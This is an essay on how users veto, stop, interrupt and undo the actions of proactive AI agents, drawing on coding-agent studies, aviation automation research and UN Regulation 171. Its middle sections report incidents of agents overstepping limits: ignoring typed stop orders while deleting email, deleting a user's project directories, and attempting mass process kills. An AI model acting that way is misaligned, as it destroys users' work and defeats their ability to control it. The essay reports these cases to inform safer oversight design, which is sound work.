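*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that holds back suggestions when a programmer is typing fast, correcting a lot or facing many errors. Many of Codellaborator's users, however, welcomed help when their code failed. Debugging accounted for 26.4 percent of users' interactions with the assistant but only four of the 55 disruptions. The same errors can mean that a person needs help or needs to be left alone, which is a reason to let users choose the triggers.

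Codellaborator also adjusted its own waiting time, adding 30 seconds each time a student ignored an offer made during inactivity. Three ignored offers would therefore raise the wait from 30 seconds to two minutes. The user doesn't have to find a setting, but the assistant can't distinguish a student who doesn't want help from one who didn't notice the offer.

Students rated how disruptive three versions of Codellaborator were on a seven-point scale. The version that acts only on request scored 1.56, the full proactive version, which shows the agent's activity, scored 3.78, and a proactive version that doesn't show it scored 4.61. Both proactive versions were clearly more disruptive than the request-only one. The difference between the two could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that showing the agent's activity makes it less disruptive.

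Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, tested timing in ordinary work. Fifteen professional developers used an assistant for five days in Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains. It offered help with code quality at three moments:

| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Developer engaged | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed (saved a finished set of) changes | 155 | 52% | Not reported |
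| After an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer declined an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The results favor making offers at natural breaks in the work, but the three offers also differed in content. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work, which a developer might welcome at any time, while after a declined edit it offered more of something the developer had just refused. Participants who engaged with an offer didn't necessarily trust the advice, since only 27 percent of participants rated the suggestions reliable.

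The developers wanted different settings. One wanted a review after every commit, while another found dismissing the offers "annoying" but wanted the assistant to move a failed edit into the chat "without even asking me". The second developer wanted fewer questions and more unrequested action, which is what a higher interruption cost produces in Horvitz's model. That combination suited this developer for one low-risk step, but it would be a bad default for somebody who dislikes questions and also wants to approve every change.

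Even an agreed schedule doesn't guarantee a good conversation. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) gave 12 graduate students an agent that checked in every morning to plan the day and every evening to review it, for a total of 336 conversations over 14 days. The students knew when to expect the agent, but it still sometimes took its turn too early, stuck rigidly to its own questions and promised things it couldn't do. A frequency setting controls when a conversation starts, but the user also needs an easy way to end it.

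### Leaving work for the night

Proactivity-Gym, a set of simulated projects that Oh and colleagues published in September 2026, tested whether agents could choose the right time for a task as well as the right intervention depth. At one point in each project, two tasks competed for limited time or resources, and only one could wait. In one case, the user had 20 minutes on the phone, which wasn't enough for both a ten-minute purchase review and a 20-minute warranty discussion. Orders closed at noon, but the user could add the warranty within 30 days. To pass, the agent had to take up the purchase and explicitly put off the warranty.

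Claude Opus 5 passed 51.7 percent of the time, and every other model averaged below 20 percent. Across all the models, agents took up the urgent task in 44.3 percent of runs but explicitly postponed the other task in only 10.8 percent. Under the strict scoring, an agent that handled the purchase but never mentioned the warranty failed. The software around the model also mattered a lot, as Claude Opus 5 passed 62.2 percent of the time in OpenClaw and 41.1 percent in Claude Code.

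The best model matched users' preferred intervention depth in 52.4 percent of cases, with failures in both directions. When the simulated user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, the agent made no valid attempt to do so in 77.2 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent for Claude Opus 5. A setting that gives an agent more freedom may therefore not reduce the number of questions the user has to answer.

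Oh and colleagues also asked their 30 human participants when they would want help. In one scenario, a person has 10 points left in a limited AI allowance and needs 8 to finish a job application. The agent could immediately spend 6 points on a work history for the next application, leaving too few for the current one. Or it could write the work history from 23:30 to 00:30, using the allowance that renews while the person sleeps, and have it ready at 07:00.

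Participants would accept correct help that competed with their current work in 26.7 percent of cases. They would accept overnight help in 97.8 percent, even when it needed about 20 minutes of corrections in the morning. The gap between these figures is slightly inflated because the question about flawed overnight work asked whether people would use it or make the material themselves. In a more direct comparison, having the work done overnight raised acceptance by 67.7 percentage points (95 percent interval, 52.2 to 82.2).

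The scenarios deliberately put immediate help at a disadvantage, so the low figure reflects competition for resources more than the effect of interruptions. When immediate help took only ten minutes to review and threatened neither the deadline nor the allowance, 64.4 percent still preferred overnight work, a clear but much smaller majority. The participants were mostly students who knew language models well, and they judged written scenarios rather than dealing with real mistakes made overnight.

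Good timing doesn't make up for acting without permission. In 68.3 percent of comparisons where the user in the scenario required approval first, participants chose an agent that asked but left out some details over one that did complete work without asking. In the week-long logs, an agent lost more trust by ignoring the user's preference than it regained by respecting it again. In the log where the agent overstepped once and then behaved well, trust started at 4.43 on a five-point scale and recovered only to 3.43, although participants rated the last action as highly appropriate.

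That choice matters more overnight, because nobody is awake to answer a question or notice a mistake. One participant preferred to have the agent work during the day because it can't be corrected midway if it "takes the wrong direction" at night. Restricting overnight work to preparation would reduce the risk. A user can reject three badly chosen slots for the budget review in a minute the next morning, but would have to write to three colleagues if the agent had already moved the meeting.

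## Stopping, vetoing and undoing an action

If an assistant moves the budget review overnight, the user can only try to undo the move the next morning. Vetoes, interruptions and full stops also come after the agent has chosen an action, but early enough to prevent some or all of it. An interruption is a kind of override in which the user gives the agent a new instruction during a run and the agent continues by following it.

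| Control | What the user must notice | Time available | State left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | The announcement | The length of the window | Nothing has changed |
| Interruption | A wrong turn during the run | Until the run ends | Finished steps remain, and the agent builds on them |
| Full stop | That the work should end | Until the last harmful step | Half-finished work, perhaps with other jobs still running |
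| Undo | A bad result | As long as a good copy survives | The earlier state, without any useful changes made since |

### Veto windows

A veto window gives users control only if they see the announcement before the window closes. Suppose someone looks at their phone once an hour, and the assistant allows ten minutes to object to an announced action. If the announcement is equally likely to arrive at any point in the hour, the user will on average see one in six announcements (about 17 percent) in time to object, and may not recognize a mistake even then.

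An hour-long window would guarantee that this user sees the message once before the window closes. The assistant can often wait that long. If it decides on Tuesday to move Thursday's review, for example, it doesn't need to do so within ten minutes. The window could instead start only when the user reads the message, which would protect somebody on a plane. But then the action would wait for as long as the message stays unread, much as it would with an approval prompt.

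### How much happens before a stop

If an agent takes *r* actions a second and stops *t* seconds after its first bad action, it takes about *r* × *t* actions in that time. At 3 actions a second, a 20-second delay allows about 60 actions. The delay includes the time the user needs to notice the problem, decide to act and reach the control, plus the time the control needs to take effect. If noticing takes 15 seconds, the agent takes about 45 actions before the user is aware of the problem, while a stop button that works instantly instead of after two seconds prevents only about six.

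Coding agents usually work more slowly than that, but their runs are short. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that programmers had agreed to share, and found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds. These figures suggest roughly one action every two seconds, although they come from different data and one is a mean while the other is a median. A person who needs 20 seconds to react would often be too late to stop the run.

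Designers can slow the agent down, delay the effects of its actions or limit how many it takes before a pause. For an agent that could take 3 actions a second and a user who needs 20 seconds to stop it, the results would be:

| Safeguard | Bad actions in effect at the stop |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| One action every two seconds | 10 |
| A 15-second delay before each action takes effect | 15 |
| A pause for confirmation after every 10 actions | 10 at most |
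| Changes stay in a draft until the user accepts them | 0 |

If an agent starts *r* actions per second and the user takes *t* seconds to stop it, delaying each action by *d* seconds reduces the number carried out before the stop from *r* × *t* to *r* × (*t* − *d*), as long as the stop also cancels the actions still waiting. At 3 actions per second, with a stop after 20 seconds and a 15-second delay, the number falls from 60 to 15. If 60 actions don't depend on one another, they can all wait at the same time, and the job takes 15 seconds longer. If each needs the result of the one before, the delays add up to 15 minutes.

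A batch limit works even if the user is slow to notice, because the agent pauses anyway. But it has to count the things affected rather than the commands, because a limit of ten commands would do little against a single command that reaches 2,000 targets. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which software runs on a computing cluster. Its permission checker flagged the commands before they ran.

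Staging gives the user the most time to stop an action, since a draft can wait for days. But it depends on someone reading the draft before accepting it, and some actions, such as phone calls, can't be drafted.

### What a working stop requires

A user needs a way to stop an agent that the agent's own processing can't delay. A typed "stop" may be another message that the model has to receive and interpret before anything changes. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking whether that would destroy unsaved work. An OpenClaw agent kept deleting its user's email despite typed orders to stop. A reliable stop control therefore acts on the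 software around the model, which can block any further action the model proposes.

The stop also has to cover everything the agent has started. In 48 percent of the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues examined, the agent had delegated at least one task to a subagent. Scheduled jobs and automatic retries can also restart work. One user in Yan's collection limited an hourly job to 17 runs and later counted 116 in the logs. Another stopped a stalled attempt to summarize a long conversation, but the next message started it again. Withdrawing the agent's access to its tools would block new requests from all these sources, but any job that another system has already accepted will continue.

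Finally, somebody has to define a safe state in advance, because stopping an agent immediately can do harm. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a Boeing 747 that lost an engine off San Francisco. The autopilot used more and more force to keep the wings level, but the displays didn't make this obvious. When the crew switched the autopilot off, they did not expect the force needed to hold the aircraft steady, and it fell 30,000 feet before they recovered.

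Users may also need to stop a system before they understand what is wrong. In 1994, an Airbus crashed on approach to Nagoya, killing 264 people, after the copilot accidentally selected a mode that set the autopilot to climb while the pilots were trying to land. Pushing against the controls didn't override it. The pilots could have disengaged the autopilot, but they never worked out that its mode was causing the problem.

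For a calendar assistant, a safe stop might mean finishing the invitations for a meeting it has already moved, starting nothing else, and listing what it did and what it cancelled. Yan recommends showing completed and cancelled actions separately. In one incident, one part of Codex made a change, another part then reported an error, and a retry created duplicate work. Feng and colleagues leave open how to design an emergency off-switch, even for agents whose users have no other control.

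When a user interrupts an agent with a new instruction, the agent must fit it to the work it has already done. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents by changing the request 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the way through a task. Larger models succeeded more often when the change came later, while smaller ones did worse, perhaps because they relied on assumptions from the old request. Whether a user can safely redirect an agent late in a task may therefore depend on the model. If the user stops the agent completely, they have to sort out the half-finished work themselves.

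### When an undo works

Undoing an action requires saving a copy of the earlier state beforehand. In another of Yan's cases, an agent failed to move some folders because the destination wasn't empty, so it deleted the originals. The user lost five project directories. Earlier in the same session, the agent had moved files to the trash, which the user could have reversed.

The copy must also be older than the mistake. One agent wrote an invisible faulty character into a file, and the user noticed only days later, by which time the backups contained it too. If a service keeps backups for seven days and the user finds an error nine days after it was made, every remaining backup contains the error.

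Restoring old files can destroy newer work. Claude Code now checks whether a project has unsaved changes before running a command that might discard them, and passes the result to its permission checker. Restoring a conversation with an agent is separate from restoring its files. After two restarts, one Codex user found an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button but didn't dare press it, because the agent might have repeated steps that had already taken effect.

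Anthropic rates harm partly by how reversible it is. On its scale from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A backup can restore the deleted rows, but the company can't undo the leak once outsiders have seen the code.

The same limit applies to everyday actions that other people see. If at 02:00 the assistant moves the 10:00 budget review, and at 08:00 the user moves it back, the calendar looks as it did before. But three colleagues have received two sets of invitations, and one may have given the 10:00 slot to somebody else. The user can apologize and rearrange, which repairs some of the damage but doesn't undo the action. An "undo send" button in an email program works only because the service delays sending the message for a few seconds, which gives the user a short time to veto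 it.

### Consent and exception in the cockpit

Aviation researchers have long compared management by consent with management by exception. Under management by consent, an automated system can't act until the pilot agrees, as with an approval prompt. Under management by exception, the system acts on its own and the pilot intervenes if something goes wrong, as with a veto or a stop.

In *Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most preferred management by consent, where automation acts only after the pilot approves, mainly because it kept them in control. They leaned more toward management by exception, where automation acts unless the pilot vetoes it, when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or were dealing with a less critical task. Automation had surprised 78.2 percent of them at some point.

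In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well consent works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic controllers). Each descent contained a different conflict, which a pilot could catch by refusing or correcting what the automation proposed. The researchers also varied the time pressure and the display design.

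Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, define the two types of conflict:

- In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, such as an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft.
- In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out a clearance badly, by doing less than the pilot expects, more, or something different.

Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so consented to actions they should have stopped. They were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss those in which the automation did more than they expected, as an AI agent does when it takes a step the user didn't request.

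On some aircraft, choosing a new runway in the flight computer also deletes the altitude limits for the descent, because a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But those limits still apply if the controller has only switched the flight to a parallel runway. According to Olson, pilots tend to check whether the system did what they expected, so they often don't look for extra changes. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page that revealed one error still missed it, on a page cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

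In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. Telling people to distrust a system may therefore not make them better at checking it.

These results suggest that consent is not a guarantee, but they don't show that exception works better, because the pilots in the experiment worked only under consent. Dekker and Woods studied exception in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999). They asked four air traffic controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot to work through incidents under proposed rules that would let aircraft choose their own routes. In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just as it began to climb near a stream of incoming traffic.

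The group considered taking control of every incoming aircraft, but that would have overloaded the controllers. Requiring pilots to announce each move would have produced too many messages to handle. Controlling only the nearest aircraft might have made collisions more likely, and a general warning could not have included where the silent aircraft was going. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

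Dekker and Woods conclude that supervisors who intervene early have little evidence to justify it, but if they wait, they may have too little time left to act. Intervening early also keeps supervisors from seeing whether it was necessary, so they struggle to learn from it. Only six people took part, but they had no time limit, so a real emergency would presumably have been harder.

The researchers recommend that automation report growing difficulty as it happens instead of sounding an alarm when it reaches its limit. For a coding agent, that could mean telling the user that a move has failed before it tries another method. In the case of the five lost directories, such a message, followed by a pause, would have given the user a last chance to save them.

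### Can watching replace approving?

Programmers seem to approve fewer of a coding agent's actions in advance, and interrupt it more often, as they gain experience. In Anthropic's figures, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with around ten sessions of Claude Code interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 percent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and those with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step and instead intervening when something goes wrong.

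Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 4.5 percent of turns, with little change over their eight months of data. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because Baumann's team tracked all users over time rather than individuals as they gained experience. Users objected far more often after the agent had finished, in about 46 percent of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent.

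More interruptions per turn don't necessarily mean closer supervision, because each turn may also contain more actions. In Anthropic's data, a prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions and one from an expert to about 12. If these groups matched new and experienced users, interruptions would fall from 1 per 100 actions for new users (5 per 100 turns, at 5 actions per turn) to 0.75 for experienced users (9 per 100 turns, at 12 actions per turn). The match is loose, since an expert in accounting may be new to Claude Code, so the calculation only illustrates how the two rates could move in opposite directions.

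An interruption rate also doesn't measure how many harmful actions people miss. In Yan's 30 incidents, nobody reported noticing the problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during it, five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 noticed only once there was damage. They fully contained the problem in six cases and partly in eight. The incidents show that even experienced developers can lose data while supervising this way, but they can't give a general success rate, because people rarely file a report when they stop an agent in time.

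Watching an agent and stepping in when needed suits work that is easy to reverse and that the user is actually following. Approving each step has a serious weakness because people may approve harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did when they accepted most of the dangerous commands. For edits to a project with good version control, letting the agent run and correcting the result probably takes less effort than approving each edit, with little risk of losing work.

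Being able to stop an agent is a poor substitute for approving its actions when an action sends a message, spends money or deletes the only copy of something, because one such action may do all the harm before anyone can respond. Few people will watch the screen throughout a long run, either. According to Baumann and colleagues, one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasts 55 minutes or more, so somebody who gives 100 prompts a day would have one about every ten days. On a run that long, an agent should wait for the user's approval before taking any irreversible step.

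## Driver assistance systems

A coding agent can stop and wait for approval, but a car at 110 km/h travels about 30 metres for each second its driver takes to decide. Vehicle regulators have therefore set detailed rules on whether the driver or the system may start a manoeuvre, how much notice the driver gets and how much force the driver needs to override the system.

Many of the rules for driver assistance systems are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. It covers systems that continuously steer and control speed while a driver supervises and remains responsible, which engineers call level 2 automation. Before selling a car with such a system, the manufacturer needs type approval, in which an authority examines the design and tests a sample vehicle.

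The regulation falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China are not part of that agreement, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). China's own mandatory standard takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

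### Three ways to start a lane change

In the regulation, a manoeuvre is a movement that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. It can start in three ways, which correspond to three familiar ways of dealing with an agent:

| | Driver-initiated | Driver-confirmed | System-initiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The driver's command | The driver's acceptance of the car's proposal | The car's own decision, after notice |
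| If the driver does nothing | The car stays in its lane | The car stays in its lane | The car changes lane |
| Equivalent for an agent | An ordinary request | An approval prompt | An announced action with a veto |

Suppose a car is doing 90 km/h on a motorway behind a slow truck, and another car is approaching in the left lane at 126 km/h.

In a driver-initiated lane change, the driver gives the command without any prompting from the car. The car normally signals for at least three seconds before a front tyre crosses the line. It must start crossing within seven seconds of beginning the procedure, unless national traffic law allows longer. When an earlier steering regulation came up for amendment in 2021, Britain, Japan and the European Commission supported allowing as much as seven seconds, while the Netherlands and Norway opposed it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle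 regulations.

The car must also leave enough room for the one behind. The approaching driver should never have to brake harder than 3 m/s², or end up closer than the distance the car in front covers in one second. If *v* is the speed of the car changing lane, *u* the speed of the approaching car and *t* the time before its driver starts to brake, and the first car holds its speed, the smallest acceptable gap is

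gap = (*u* − *v*)*t* + (*u* − *v*)² / (2 × 3) + *v* × 1

Here *v* is 25 m/s and *u* is 35 m/s. The regulation sets *t* at 0.4 seconds if the car has already been moving sideways for at least a second while its sensors detected the approaching vehicle. The gap must then be at least 4 + 16.7 + 25, or about 46 metres. Otherwise *t* is 1.4 seconds and the minimum gap is about 56 metres. If the gap is too small, the car doesn't change lanes on the driver's command and must report that it has cancelled the manoeuvre.

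In a driver-confirmed lane change, the car first displays a proposal to the driver, such as overtaking a truck. It may propose a manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason, and has to allow enough time for an answer. Once the driver accepts, the car checks again that the lane is clear and that the reason still exists. If the truck has taken an exit in the meantime, the car should stay in its lane, even though the driver has accepted.

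The safety margins are wider when the car proposes a lane change and the driver confirms it than when the driver initiates it. If its sensors detect no vehicle behind, the car must assume that one is approaching just beyond their range. It assumes that this vehicle is travelling at the speed limit for a driver-initiated change and 10 percent faster for a driver-confirmed one, up to 130 km/h in both cases. By the same formula, a car doing 80 km/h on a road with a limit of 100 needs sensors that reach about 30 metres back for a driver-initiated change and 37 for a driver-confirmed one. The car should also aim not to make the approaching driver brake, unless traffic makes it necessary.

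The 2024 text covered system-initiated manoeuvres and called for three seconds' notice where possible, but left most of the detailed requirements blank. The 01 series of amendments, published the following year, filled them in (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). When the car announces that it will overtake a truck, for example, the driver must have time to reject the manoeuvre through an easily accessible control. If the driver rejects it, the car may not start the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. By contrast, when a user refuses a coding agent's request, the refusal usually blocks only one command.

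The 01 series replaced the fixed three seconds' notice with a requirement to give the driver enough time to understand the manoeuvre and the surrounding traffic, so a complicated manoeuvre needs more notice than a simple one. It also requires the car to display whether it might currently start manoeuvres by itself or will wait for the driver. Without that display, a driver who is used to confirming manoeuvres could mistake an announcement for a question and assume that ignoring it will prevent the manoeuvre.

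### Checking that the driver can object

A car with a camera pointed at the driver can at least detect where the driver is looking, while an email assistant usually can't tell whether its user has seen the announcement of an action in time to veto it.

Under the 2024 text, the car may wait up to five seconds after the driver looks away before asking them to look back at the road, so a driver could miss an entire three-second notice before any warning was due. The 01 series therefore adds checks. The car may not start a manoeuvre within seven seconds of asking the driver to look at the road. It must also announce a lane change through a second channel, such as sound or vibration, unless it has established that the driver saw the visual message. Even when the driver confirms a manoeuvre, the car should check that they have recently looked in the relevant direction, so pressing "yes" without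 looking is not enough. A coding agent, by contrast, accepts an approval even if the user gave it reflexively.

If the driver keeps looking away, the 2024 text sets these latest times for each step:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asks the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeats the request more insistently, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Tells the driver to take control immediately |
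| 18 seconds | Starts bringing itself to a safe stop |

At 130 km/h, a car covers 650 metres in 18 seconds. When the 01 series allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel on motorways, it shortened the first step at high speeds. The limit in hands-off mode is 5 seconds up to 60 km/h and 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h, and in between it falls in a straight line:

limit = 5 − 1.5 × (speed − 60) / 70

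A driver at 95 km/h gets a request after at most 4.25 seconds. At 130 km/h, the whole sequence can still take 16.5 seconds, during which the car travels almost 600 metres.

The 01 series also requires the car to disable the assistance for drivers who don't supervise it. The lockout follows a forced stop or repeated serious warnings and lasts for at least 30 minutes of driving. The 2024 text required a lockout only after more than one forced stop, but that lockout lasted until the car's next start. A coding agent could similarly stop accepting one-click approval for irreversible actions after a user approved forty prompts in a row, each within a second. This might annoy users who had good reason to approve quickly, so it would need testing first.

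Neither version can detect whether a driver who is looking at the road is thinking about something else. The regulation's introduction acknowledges this and adds that drivers are likely to supervise less as systems improve.

The 01 series also relies on a weaker safeguard. While parked, a car that can start manoeuvres on its own must ask the driver to confirm that they have read and understood the information about the system. It must ask at least once a month, or every three months if it can tell its users apart, and it can skip drivers it recognises as having already answered. Drivers may well click through the request, as programmers do with approval prompts.

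### Steering, braking and switching off

Under Regulation 171, a driver assistance system must yield when the driver resists it, which the autopilot at Nagoya did not do. The driver must be able to override the steering with no more than 50 newtons of force, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram bag. The driver's input takes priority without any software having to interpret what the driver meant.

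Designers still have to decide what happens after a light touch on the wheel. If any input switches the steering assistance off, a driver who swerves slightly around a pothole may wrongly assume the car is still keeping to its lane. If the car blends the driver's input with its own, the driver can steer around the pothole without losing the assistance, but may be less sure who is steering. The regulation permits both designs. The assistance may stay active during an override as long as the driver has priority, and the car may allow small corrections within the lane.

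The 01 series is more specific about overrides during a manoeuvre. The car must abandon a lane change if the driver steers against it, but may continue if the driver steers in the same direction or makes only a minor correction. The car therefore has to distinguish opposition from help, which is easier to do from steering than it is for an AI agent to do from a typed comment such as "careful with Thursday".

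If the driver accelerates harder than the system, the driver's input takes priority, and the assistance resumes afterwards. Under the 2024 text, braking harder than the system ended its control of speed until the driver took a separate action to restore it. The 01 series lets the assistance resume by itself if the braking slowed the vehicle by no more than 30 km/h in two seconds. After harder braking, the driver must still restore it, presumably because such braking suggests that something was seriously wrong.

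### How long a setting lasts

Drivers can switch off the whole system or a single feature. If the manufacturer offers them separately, a driver might keep lane-keeping on and turn off assisted lane changes. These controls are coarser than the rules in a coding agent, but drivers have to understand them well enough to use them in traffic.

The regulation is unusually specific about how long each choice lasts:

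| Driver's choice | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Switching the system on | At most until the next start |
| Rejecting an announced manoeuvre (01 series) | Until circumstances change or a collision is imminent |
| Overriding the car by accelerating | Until the driver stops doing so |
| Overriding the car by braking hard | Until the driver restores the assistance |
| Silencing the signal for a new speed limit | Permanently, if the driver wishes |

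The system is off at every start, whatever the driver chose on the previous trip, until the driver deliberately turns it on. An automatic engine restart at a traffic light doesn't count as a new start. Permission for the car to steer therefore expires by the next start, unlike a "don't ask again" rule in a coding agent.

The European Union separately requires speed assistance in new cars, with the opposite default. Drivers can switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. In both cases, the car returns to what regulators consider the safer state. The two resets feel very different to drivers, who press a button once per trip either to get automated steering they like or to be rid of speed warnings they dislike.

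Regulation 171 has its own rules for systems that adjust speed to the limit. Suppose a driver sets a maximum of 90 km/h on a road with a limit of 100. If the limit rises to 120, the car must stay at 90. If it falls to 80, the car must slow to 80 without waiting for permission, though the driver can override it with the accelerator. Manufacturers may let drivers confirm or reject speed changes in advance, but may not let them set a standing margin above the limit, such as 10 km/h. The car may thus slow down by itself, but may exceed the speed the driver chose only with the driver's consent. Under the same principle, an email assistant could hold back a message without being asked, but could send one only when asked.

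### From confirmation to notice

Regulators first required the driver's involvement in each manoeuvre and then relaxed that requirement in stages:

| Version | Hands off the wheel | Manoeuvres the car starts itself | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | No | Named, with most requirements left blank | In force since 22 September 2024 |
| 01 series | On motorways, up to 130 km/h | On motorways, hands on | Binding since 26 September 2025 |
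| 02 series | On motorways | On motorways, hands off; on other roads, hands on | Adopted in June 2026 |

The original text mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left their requirements blank, which caused confusion because a manufacturer could have read the mention as permission to build them. A 2025 supplement removed references to these manoeuvres to reduce the risk of misinterpretation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, all 41 parties present voted for it, out of 61 that apply the regulation. The supplement did not reverse the policy. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* summarizes a parallel supplement to the 01 series and mentions only guidance on exchanging incident reports, so the newer rules for these manoeuvres presumably stayed in place.

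In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles endorsed the draft 02 series. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes the draft's main additions as system-initiated manoeuvres away from motorways and during hands-off driving, along with better driver monitoring. The 01 series already allowed cars to overtake on a motorway without confirmation, but only while the driver was expected to keep hold of the wheel.

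GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) lists the 02 series among the amendments adopted in the final vote in June 2026. Countries have six months to object before adopted amendments take effect. The UN formally notified countries of the 01 series on 26 March 2025, and since none objected, it became binding on 26 September (United Nations, 2025). The same procedure would bring the 02 series into force around January 2027. A UN official also told reporters to expect January 2027 for the separate rules on fully driverless cars, adopted at the same session.

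A permission can also expand when a definition changes. The 01 series applies its motorway rules to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. In May 2026, the working party discussed adding "highway-like" roads. A draft summarized by GlobalAutoRegs defines these as having at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a physical barrier between directions, and no level crossings or junctions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that China's expert said the concept didn't fit China's road classes and Norway's asked what safety benefit it would bring. The working party sent the draft on for a vote in November. Category rules for agents can expand in the same way. If a company redefines "internal recipients" to include contractors, an agent that may email internal recipients can now email contractors too,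 although nobody has edited its rule.

### Objections to the 2026 rules

The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, objected within days of the January decision. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), it argued that people pay less attention as a system becomes more capable, yet under the new rules drivers must watch for long periods and then step in within a split second. It added that looking at the road doesn't prove a driver is ready to act, and that the driver stays fully liable for whatever the car does. It also wants an EU agency to investigate crashes, as a federal agency does in the United States.

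Norway's representative welcomed the stricter monitoring but said driver assistance under the draft might come too close to automated driving, because drivers could take their hands off the wheel while the car started its own manoeuvres. The distinction matters because an automated system has to handle every situation reasonably expected within its limits, while an assistance system may rely on the driver to make up for its mistakes.

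China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them again, and Norway asked a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each series of amendments added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one. The working party's chair said he expected the regulation to improve safety, like any other under the working party's authority, and that he would welcome data from the delegations.

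That reply explains why the amendments came so quickly, but it doesn't answer the question about evidence. The safety council also gives no figures showing that manoeuvres the car starts itself cause more crashes than those the driver confirms. Both sides agree that better systems encourage drivers to rely on them too much, and the regulation's introduction warns of this. They disagree about whether cameras and warnings can compensate for it.

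The experiment on consent with Boeing 757 pilots suggests that asking for confirmation doesn't guarantee that a driver has checked the lane. But a car that needs confirmation won't act on a proposal the driver misses. The case for removing confirmation would be stronger if manufacturers published how often drivers refuse the car's proposals and how often a refusal prevents a dangerous move.

### How inspectors test the controls

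An approval authority's staff conduct or witness physical tests on a track or public road instead of relying on the manufacturer's description of an override. The tests must cover overrides, which staff can measure against the 50-newton limit. To test the off switch, an inspector could turn the assistance on, switch it off while the car is moving, confirm that no other system has taken over the steering, then restart the car and check that the assistance is still off.

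In the standard lane-change test, the car follows a vehicle travelling at least 20 km/h below the car's set speed, then moves 3.5 metres sideways into the next lane. Nobody may correct the steering during the test, since that could hide a fault. A car could therefore pass and still be hard to override, so inspectors also need a separate override test.

Basic tests of the car's driving take place at least twice. If one of the two runs fails, the inspectors repeat it once, and the car passes with two good runs. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of passing is

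*p*² + 2*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

A car that succeeds in 90 percent of runs would pass the test 97 percent of the time, and one that succeeds in 80 percent of runs would pass about 90 percent of the time. Two or three runs can expose a control that doesn't work, but not one that fails once in a thousand uses. Authorities can demand more runs. They also vary the conditions, deliberately introduce faults, audit the design and watch the car in real traffic.

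After approval, manufacturers must keep monitoring the system and report any crash they learn of that injures someone or sets off an airbag, if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before the crash. This includes crashes where the system switched itself off just before impact. Their annual reports must include the distance driven, the number of forced stops and how often the system deactivated itself. The minimum list in the 2024 text omits how often drivers overrode the system, so an authority could receive complete reports for years without learning whether drivers were constantly correcting the car.

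Approval also applies to identifiable software. If an update changes the system in a relevant way, the manufacturer has to tell the authority, which can accept the change, ask for more tests or require a new approval.

### What software agents can borrow

Some of these rules would work for agents with little change. A calendar assistant could check, just before it moves the budget review, that the user's dentist appointment is still on Thursday, even if the user approved the move on Tuesday. It could treat a rejected move as rejected until something relevant changes. It could show whether it is currently treating silence as approval. Developers could retest a stop button whenever they change the model or the software around it, as carmakers may have to after an update.

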